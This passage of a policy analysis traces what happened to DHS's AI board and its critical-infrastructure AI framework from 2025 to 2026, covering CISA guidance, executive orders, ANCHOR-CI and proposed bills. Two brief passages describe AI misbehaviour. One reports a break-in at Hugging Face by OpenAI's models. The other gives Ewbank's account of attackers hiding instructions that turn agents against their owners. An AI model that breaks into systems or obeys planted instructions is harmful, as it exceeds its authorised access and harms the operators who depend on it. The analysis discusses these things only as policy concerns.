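The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who had worked with two DHS committees under Presidents Bush and Obama, disagreed that this was normal. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), he called the dismissals "based solely on politics" and predicted that DHS would end up with committees that told Trump what he wanted to hear. In his experience, DHS officials had carefully kept party politics out. One colleague wrote "liberal Democrat" on a form about political affiliation and still got a seat under Bush or Obama. But Bellovin did not discuss the AI board,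 and the review panel was the only DHS committee he still followed. The March notice later abolished both committees he had worked with but did not list the review panel.

Peters made the broadest protest. In his letter of 29 January he accepted that "every President has the right to their own advisors", but called dismissing everyone without replacements ready "brash and shortsighted". He asked Noem to reinstate the members or appoint qualified successors quickly. His examples were the review panel, committees on aviation security and telecommunications, and bodies that Congress had required, such as one on school safety. The AI board appears only in the list attached to the letter.

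These arguments do not apply well to the AI board. No statute required the board, so closing it did not breach any duty to Congress. It had no publicly known investigation under way. Thompson and Bellovin feared that loyalists would take over the committees, but Noem abolished this one without appointing anybody to it. In March, a critic quoted by the American Institute of Physics said the administration's treatment of science committees across the government aimed "to silence independent scientific advice". That description fits the board poorly, since most of its members were company chiefs.

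Mayorkas had made a better case for the board in November, when he said it was "exceedingly rare" for leading AI developers to deal directly with civil society groups on these questions. DHS could get technical advice from OpenAI or Microsoft without a board, but it would find it harder to get their chief executives to negotiate a text with civil rights lawyers. The board had done that at least once.

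No public protest by any board member has come to light, and the press coverage of the dismissals quotes none of them. The companies may have wanted good relations with the new administration, or the members may have thought their work was mostly done. The civil rights leaders had less commercial reason to keep quiet, so their apparent silence may mean that they did not think the board was worth defending, but this is a guess.

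### The framework's formal status

Neither DHS nor CISA appears to have withdrawn the framework, replaced it or marked it as archived. Section 3(b) of Trump's order of 20 January required two White House policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to "rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate". The framework came out of Executive Order 14110, so the review should have covered it, but no published decision about it has turned up.

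CISA's website provides the best evidence that the framework survived. In October 2025, seven months after the board's abolition, CISA still listed the framework first among DHS publications on its *Partner AI Publications* page and called it "groundbreaking guidance". CISA had removed Biden's AI order, the voluntary commitments by AI companies and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights from the page, and had added Trump's order, but it had left the framework in. This is some evidence that CISA did not regard the framework as cancelled, though it does not show that anyone there was promoting it or helping companies to use it.

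DHS could abandon the framework without formally withdrawing it, so the lack of a formal withdrawal means less than it would for a regulation. To repeal a binding rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons that a court can review, and companies must obey the rule until the process is over. With the framework, DHS could stop mentioning the document, assign no staff to it and let the sector versions lapse, without making an announcement that anyone could challenge.

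Companies' legal position was the same in March 2025 as in November 2024. Operators could still follow or ignore the recommendations, and could enforce any they had written into contracts with their AI suppliers.

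## What has done the board's work since, March 2025 to December 2026

No single body took over the board's two functions, which were to advise on guidance and to bring AI companies, operators and civil rights groups together with government. CISA and the White House issued new guidance, mostly about security. DHS did not replace CIPAC, the older forum it had abolished along with the board, until July 2026.

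### Use of the framework

Nobody appears to have measured how many organisations follow the framework. The public evidence consists of references to it, which show only that the writers knew about it.

On 19 November 2024, five days after the launch, WaterISAC encouraged its members to review the framework if they used AI or were thinking about using it (*DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI*, 2024). WaterISAC passes security information to water utilities, so the notice probably reached the right people, but it does not show that any utility changed its practice.

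Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, discussed the framework in more detail in a 2026 HSToday analysis, *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*. She called it and a later CISA document "a meaningful foundation", but she wanted mandatory rules built on them, so her praise doesn't show that the voluntary framework was working.

Federal agencies themselves made little use of the framework. CISA still listed it on its website in October 2025, but two months later recommended 16 other resources to operators adding AI to industrial equipment and left the framework out. The omission was probably not part of a purge of Biden-era work, because the list includes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and a playbook on sharing information about AI security incidents, which CISA (2025) released six days before Biden left office. NIST staff did not mention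 the DHS framework either when they announced their own project on AI in critical infrastructure in April 2026.

No company policy, state law or technical standard is known to be based on the framework. Some companies may follow it through contracts with their AI suppliers, but outsiders rarely see those contracts. The framework recommends controlling access to data and training staff, which many companies would have done anyway, so a survey that found them doing so would not show that the framework was the reason.

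### Guidance from CISA, NIST and the White House

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that DHS create an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to circulate AI security warnings across all critical infrastructure sectors. According to Cybersecurity Dive, this would be the first such centre not tied to one sector. MeriTalk reports that the plan also called for DHS to write guidance for industry on AI-specific vulnerabilities and to share those that federal agencies already knew about. The plan kept one of the framework's main requests to developers, that they make AI systems "secure by design", according to CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense*.

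The AI-ISAC could have eased the reluctance to share information that board members complained about in 2024. But in February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that Andersen said the government wanted "to get that relationship right" with industry.

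The most detailed later guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA published on 3 December 2025 with other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of six allied countries. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment, such as the pumps in a water plant. The principles are voluntary and are written for owners and operators.

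The guidance from CISA and its partners keeps most of the framework's recommendations for operators and makes them more specific. Where the framework recommended "appropriate" human involvement, the guidance advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". An operator should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. If it chooses AI, it should test the system away from live equipment, decide how badly the system must perform before the plant switches back to non-AI controls, and make sure staff can still run the plant by hand. The guidance also includes a worked example that an engineer could use more easily than the framework's general advice. It describes a tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets such as 25%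 less downtime.

In the principles, developers' duties remain mainly as contract terms for operators to demand. Under the principles, operators should negotiate contracts that require vendors to explain their AI features, say where the models run, disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator switch the features off. As with the framework, small utilities may lack the bargaining power to get such terms. The principles contain no recommendation that developers look for dangerous capabilities before release or support independent assessments of risky models.

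CISA and its partners leave out civil rights, stating in an appendix that the guidance does not discuss "fairness, bias, and ethics" and referring readers to NIST. That is a reasonable limit for a document about pumps and generators. But critical infrastructure also includes banks that decide on loans and hospitals that decide on care, where a secure and reliable system can still treat people unfairly. The principles also have no equivalent of the framework's advice to tell the public about AI use.

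CISA thanks BP, five technology companies and some Australian infrastructure organisations for contributing to the principles. Of the named companies, only Cisco had held a seat on the board, and none is a leading developer of general AI models. This may explain why the principles cover industrial equipment at length but developers only briefly. The principles did establish a common approach with other countries, which Mayorkas had promised in 2024.

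NIST is also planning a version of its AI framework for critical infrastructure, but that work is at an earlier stage. In April 2026 Sheh and Stanley were still inviting people to contribute. They plan to guide developers as well as operators, which would make their version closer than CISA's principles to the way the DHS framework divides responsibilities. They do not mention civil rights in their note, but they promise to address NIST's existing characteristics of trustworthy AI, which include privacy and the management of harmful bias. Whether operators get guidance on those subjects may depend on how NIST revises its general framework.

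On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which encourages developers of advanced models to give the government and certain infrastructure operators access 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for working with developers, according to Latham & Watkins. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* adds that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the models.

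These provisions keep the framework's idea of checking models for dangerous capabilities before release. They go further because operators might get to try a model themselves. Thirty days may be enough to discover that a new model can break into a common type of industrial controller, but it is hardly enough to fix every plant that uses that controller.

The order mostly offers operators tools. Its text in the Federal Register calls for giving "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" better access to cybersecurity services and, "where appropriate", to advanced models. Rural Health Information Hub's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order directs DHS to issue "binding operational directives" for this purpose. Such directives bind only civilian federal agencies, so they give hospitals and utilities no new duties.

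None of these provisions deals with bias, privacy or openness to the public. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes the administration as governing AI through cybersecurity, national security and procurement instead of a regulatory regime. On 29 September the White House unveiled another executive order and an accord with industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The DHS framework had also relied on voluntary action, but it recommended advancing standards through law.

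### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

CIPAC had run for nearly two decades when Noem abolished it. Some sectors then stopped raising sensitive issues with the government, Smart Cities Dive reports. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that the oil and natural gas sector withheld the findings of its cyber working group until DHS could restore legal protections. Closing CIPAC therefore did more immediate damage than closing the AI board, whose members are not publicly known to have exchanged that kind of information.

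On 30 June 2026, DHS unveiled a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), an umbrella for four kinds of council. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reported, citing a source, that Markwayne Mullin, who had succeeded Noem as Secretary, wanted to repair relations with operators who felt abandoned.

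| Council | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Sector | A single critical infrastructure sector, with separate councils for companies and for the agencies that oversee them |
| Cross-sector | Dependencies between sectors, and threats that affect several at once |
| Industry | An industry whose companies work in more than one sector |
| Regional | Operators in one part of the country, including rural areas |

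CISA manages the councils. Under CIPAC, industries chose their own representatives. Now the federal agencies responsible for each sector can recommend members, but CISA's director has the final say. FDD thinks this could help CISA convene the right people faster in an emergency, but wants CISA to publish its selection criteria and explain its choices. Companies may be less candid with a council if they do not understand how the government picked its members.

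Like the board, ANCHOR-CI is exempt from FACA, and DHS again cited the "sensitive nature of the subject matter". The reason is more convincing here because these councils are meant to discuss actual vulnerabilities. DHS set up ANCHOR-CI for two years and can renew it for two-year terms without limit.

Accounts of ANCHOR-CI's legal protections conflict, perhaps because they describe different protections. FDD writes that ANCHOR-CI preserves those of CIPAC, and describes the exemption from open-meeting rules, which ANCHOR-CI does have. Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the missing protection had let executives discuss incidents in a group without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC,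 which shares threat information among health organisations, said industry leaders had counted on it.

A separate federal law on sharing cyber threat information was not a reliable substitute. In early 2026, Congress was extending it for short periods at a time, according to FDD (2026), which called for a long-term renewal.

ANCHOR-CI replaces CIPAC and was not designed to replace the board. Accounts of it mention no reserved place for AI developers. Some could join through the information technology sector, and CISA could perhaps create an AI industry council, since the industry's products are used in every sector. Civil rights groups have a weaker claim to membership, because DHS described the members as operators, government officials and "organizations with direct responsibility" for security and resilience. That description would hardly cover the three civil rights groups that had sat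 on the board.

The June order's "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" comes closer to connecting AI developers with operators. Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form it in voluntary collaboration with both groups, after consulting CISA and other security agencies. But it covers only cybersecurity, which was one part of the board's remit.

### The White House task force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. It is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with critical infrastructure organisations, AI firms and civil society groups, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. On paper, its range of contacts is closer to the board's than that of any other body since the board's dismissal. But the board gave outsiders seats and asked for their advice, while "engagement" could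 mean much less, such as a briefing.

CISA was missing from the announcement. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that it was still absent from public discussion of the task force four weeks later, and that experts warned the group could struggle to work with operators without it. The warning is plausible because CISA manages ANCHOR-CI and already knows many of the operators. CISA staff may be helping out of public view, but operators would still have to work out whom to call about a problem with an AI system.

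In late November the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) described the administration's work as "coordinated". That description is hard to reconcile with the public plans for the AI task force, which leave out the main civilian cybersecurity agency.

### Proposals to fill the gap

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board whose design avoids several of the DHS board's problems.

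| | DHS board | Warner's proposed board |
|---|---|---|
| Location | DHS | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| Chair | Secretary of Homeland Security | A member elected by the others |
| Outside members | Company chiefs, state and city leaders, academics and civil rights leaders | Technical experts from inside and outside AI companies, specialists in testing models, and others with useful knowledge |
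| Conflicts of interest | Members represented their organisations | Members disclose their interests and withdraw from decisions that would benefit them |
| Meetings | Exempt from FACA | Public notice and minutes, with closed sessions for sensitive matters |

Because Congress would require this board by law, a later Secretary could not abolish it with a notice. It would also be more technical. Its members would work out how to identify dangerous models and write best practices for developers, including on cybersecurity and risks from developers' own staff. The bill reserves no seats for operators or civil rights groups, although the Secretary of Commerce could appoint people from either.

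Other parts of the bill are compulsory. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to comply within a week of being notified would face a penalty of at least $100,000 a day. Operators could use a secure test-bed to see how an unreleased model might affect their systems. This would give a small utility some of the information that it would have to negotiate for under the framework.

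A bipartisan bill from the same month would give DHS much more power than it had when it wrote the framework. The department could order the shutdown of AI systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The sponsors cited the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. A shutdown might stop a dangerous system, but it could also cause a failure if a power grid or hospital depended on that system, so operators would need the backup arrangements that the framework and CISA's principles recommend.

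Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass before then, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

The third proposal is to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, which needs no new advisory board. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the government to do this in August 2026, with CISA as the lead agency for cyberthreats. The group argues that many services depend on a few models, so a single attack could spread across sectors (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Designation can bring threat intelligence, security software and help after an incident, often for free. It could also give AI developers their own sector council under ANCHOR-CI.

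Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told Johnson that frontier models would one day count as critical infrastructure, but possibly within an existing sector such as information technology. He said the space and cloud industries had made similar requests, and he expected agencies to fight over which one would lead. There were still sixteen sectors when Johnson wrote, and no decision to add AI has been reported since.

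### How much coordination

FDD gives a practical reason to keep coordination light: many operators already take part in federal, regional and industry bodies, so ANCHOR-CI's extra councils could mean duplicate meetings for companies with few staff. DHS also argues that security is "most effectively owned and managed at the state and local levels". Smart Cities Dive reports that operators doubt this because they think local governments are unprepared for sophisticated hackers.

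Another argument for a light touch is that AI changes quickly. Rules written in 2024 with chatbots in mind might have fitted badly by 2026, when companies were using AI agents, which take actions on their own. Ewbank sees agents as a reason for stricter rules, because an attacker can hide instructions in material that an agent reads and make it act against its owner. She wants DHS and CISA to require protection against such attacks, human override, records of every action an agent takes, and limits on the damage a compromised agent can do.

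Ewbank thinks these changes are possible "within existing policy authority". That seems doubtful, because DHS has limited powers and she also asks for the agencies that oversee each sector to receive "explicit authority" over AI agents. But the complaint about meetings doesn't undermine her proposal, since a small utility might find it easier to buy an agent that already met a legal minimum than to attend another council meeting about what to ask its supplier.

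Some in industry also want more than a light-touch approach. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity. It argues that keeping services running should be a central aim of US policy on AI security, and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration.

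*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 3 December, argues that infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and notes that they have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. AI needs power, water and telecommunications, and the companies that supply them now increasingly rely on AI. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails.

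The comparison with the internet supports Pendleton and colleagues' case for acting early. A utility can plan for manual operation fairly cheaply while it still employs people who know how to run the plant, but rebuilding those skills after they leave would be much harder. The comparison does not settle whether safeguards should be compulsory, and Pendleton and colleagues address companies as well as governments.
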